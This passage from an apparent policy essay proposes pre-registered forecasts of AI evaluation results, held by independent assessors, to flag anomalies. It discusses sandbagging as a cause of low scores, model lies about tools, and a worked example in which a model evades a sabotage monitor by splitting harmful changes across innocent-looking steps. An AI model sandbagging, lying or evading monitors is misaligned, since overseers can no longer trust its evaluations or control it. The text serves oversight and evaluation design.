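Here n is the number of past cases, s is the standard deviation of their errors, and t is a factor from standard tables that is larger when there are fewer cases. For eight cases, the tolerance is 2.5 standard deviations. The 95/95 limit would be wider, at 3.7 standard deviations, but the narrower range is enough for deciding whether to investigate one model.

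| Quantity | Forecast, corrected for bias | Standard deviation of past errors | Review criterion | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.951 | 0.004 | 1.941 to 1.961 | None |
| Software problems solved | 66% | 4 points | 56% to 76% | None |
| Lies about tools, per 100,000 replies | 30 | Factor of 1.5 | 11 to 83 | At most 100 |
| Sabotage caught by the monitor | 92% | 2 points | 87% to 97% | At least 85% |

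Replayed conversations gave an initial forecast for lying of 20 per 100,000. Real rates had averaged 1.5 times such forecasts, so the developer raised it to 30 per 100,000. Errors in rate forecasts tend to be multiplicative, so the tolerance is a factor of about 2.8 (1.5 to the power 2.5) rather than a fixed amount. The developer's safety case sets the acceptance criteria, which don't depend on the forecasts.

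The developer takes the measurements in stages as the model is developed. It measures the loss when pretraining ends. Before its own staff start using the model, it runs the model on the software problems and tests the monitor. It then measures the rate of lying during a release to a small share of users. The results of each stage must be acceptable before the next begins, as when operators raise a reactor's power in steps.

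False alarms add up here too. If the four errors are independent, almost one in five sound models will miss at least one review criterion. A missed review criterion should therefore lead to an investigation, and only a failed acceptance criterion should block the next stage by itself.

### Why a low score needs investigating

The measured loss is 1.954, and the monitor catches 93% of the sabotage attempts. But the model solves only 51% of the software problems, 15 points below the forecast. The choice of problems contributes a standard error of about 2 points, which is too small to explain the gap.

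A company might be tempted to note that the model is less capable than expected, and so presumably less dangerous, and carry on. That would be a mistake, because the score is low for some reason and several of the possible reasons are bad news:

| Possible cause | What investigators would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Weak elicitation (the test did not bring out what the model can do) | The score rises with more time, better tools or clearer instructions |
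| A fault in later training | Earlier versions of the model score higher, and extra time or tools help little |
| Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging | A little extra training restores the score, or the model fails mainly on tests it recognises |
| A poor forecast | Nothing restores the score, and related models also fall short |

Extra training on similar problems can bring out ability that the test setup missed as well as ability that the model was hiding, so improvement after training does not by itself distinguish the two. Investigators would have to read the model's attempts and try several methods. Patel and colleagues measured the probabilities the model assigns to correct solutions, which requires less cooperation from the model.

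The EU Code already calls for companies to minimise both weak elicitation and sandbagging. A company can check whether it has succeeded by comparing a new model's results with a forecast, as long as the earlier models used to make the forecast performed to their full ability. If they underperformed too, the forecast will be too low and the new model's results will appear to match it.

In this example, the investigators read the failed attempts and find that the test software stops the model after 50 actions. Earlier models rarely needed that many. The new model works in smaller steps and reached the limit on 110 of the 500 problems. With a limit of 200 actions, it solves 80 of those 110, and its score rises to 67%.

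That nearly matches the forecast, but the investigators chose the correction after seeing the result. They therefore predict the model's score on a second set of problems, which nobody has yet tried with it, and then test the model on them with the new limit.

They also have to check which other tests used the old limit, and the monitor's test did. When they repeat it with 200 actions, the monitor catches only 324 of the 400 attempts, because the model can now spread a harmful change over many innocent-looking steps. That is 81%, below the acceptance criterion of 85%, so the developer must improve the monitor or restrict the model to short tasks before its staff can use it. Without a forecast for the software score, the developer might have seen 51% as mildly disappointing and kept relying on the monitor's earlier result of 93%.

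### Who should hold the record?

A developer has the data and expertise to make the predictions, but it also wants to release the model, so someone else should have a copy of the record before testing starts. To keep its plans confidential, the developer could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. An assessor who later receives the record can use the hash to confirm that it is the original.

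A hash proves that the record hasn't changed, but the developer could still have set unreasonable tolerances, or prepared three records and revealed the one that fitted. To check this, an assessor would need access to the earlier errors and the test logs, which few outsiders had until recently.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

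A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). This review is the closest of these projects to a prediction check because it examines whether test results are a good guide to behaviour.

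NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access chief executive Sam Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short but welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

For a prediction record, the length of an assessor's access matters as much as its depth. An assessor who stays for six weeks can check one record, but setting a tolerance requires prediction errors from many models over several years. The EU Code requires companies to keep details of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, which is long enough. But the companies keep the documents themselves and provide them when the AI Office asks. The full report on a model isn't due until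 the day of release, and sometimes up to 15 business days later, so it can't serve as a record fixed before testing.

It would make sense for the developer to make the forecasts, an embedded assessor to approve the tolerances before testing, and a public body such as the AI Office to keep every record, including those for models the developer never releases. An archive of only released models would leave out the cases most likely to contain large forecast errors.

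The assessor should also be present before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A record that covered only the finished model would come too late to help with those risks.

If the company that pays an assessor can also replace it, the assessor has a reason to approve generous tolerances. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. No standards for such work exist yet.

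METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, then reviewed it again to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them (METR, 2026). Prediction records should be kept the same way, so that a corrected forecast never replaces the original.

### Could developers game it?

The easiest way to pass is to widen the tolerances. AI companies have loosened their own rules before. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set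 the pace. A company under competitive pressure could make a similar argument for a wider tolerance.

A fixed formula for the tolerance would help, because the company could then widen it only by making larger errors. The record should also state what size of fault the test can detect, so that an assessor can see how much a wider tolerance would weaken the test. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a tolerance of 10 points detects a fault that lowers the score by 20 points about 99% of the time. Doubling the tolerance reduces this to 50%.

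Forecasters have a standard way to discourage ranges that are too wide or too narrow. For a 95% range, they use:

penalty = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the result falls outside it

Suppose the result is 71%. A predicted range of 56% to 76% gets a penalty of 20 points, the width of the range, and a range of 36% to 96% gets 60. An overconfident range of 64% to 68% gets 4 points for its width plus 40 for each of the 3 points by which it missed, for a total of 124. Over many predictions, a developer gets the lowest average penalty by giving the range it believes. Publishing each company's average would reward accuracy without punishing any company for a single miss.

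More subtly, a developer could make the result fit the forecast by trying several test setups and reporting the one that agrees, or by training until the score reaches the predicted value. To prevent the first, the record has to specify the setup, and the assessor can draw the problems from a reserve that the developer hasn't seen. To expose the second, the record should include the planned amount of training, so that any extra shows up as a discrepancy. A determined company could still steer one score, but steering the loss, the score, the misbehaviour rate and the monitor's performance all at once would be much harder.

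Penalties for missing a forecast would make such tricks more attractive. They would also discourage strong elicitation, since a team that tries harder might push a score out of the predicted range. Companies should face consequences for failing to record or investigate a miss, and for failing an acceptance criterion, but not for missing a forecast. Anthropic treats the goals in its safety roadmap similarly. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will grade its progress in public and try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it.

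The hardest objection to answer is that models change too fast for anyone to build up a history. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the formula gives a tolerance of about 20 points after three models, 10 after eight and 9 after twenty, so most of the narrowing happens by the eighth model. A company that made two comparable predictions a year would need four years to reach eight. Four such companies could get there in one year by pooling their errors, if their methods were similar enough to justify combining them.

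Some quantities also stay useful for longer than others. A benchmark may become too easy within two years, but developers can measure loss on the same text for every model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.951 is a perplexity of about 7. Outsiders can use a public series like this to make their own forecasts for the next model and learn how large their errors usually are.

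None of this helps much when a company changes its training method completely. The EU Code lets companies skip some evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, but only if it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A new frontier model will usually not meet that condition. Its developer is then more like engineers starting a new type of reactor than operators restarting a plant after its thirtieth refuelling, and should plan for wider tolerances, additional tests and a slower release.
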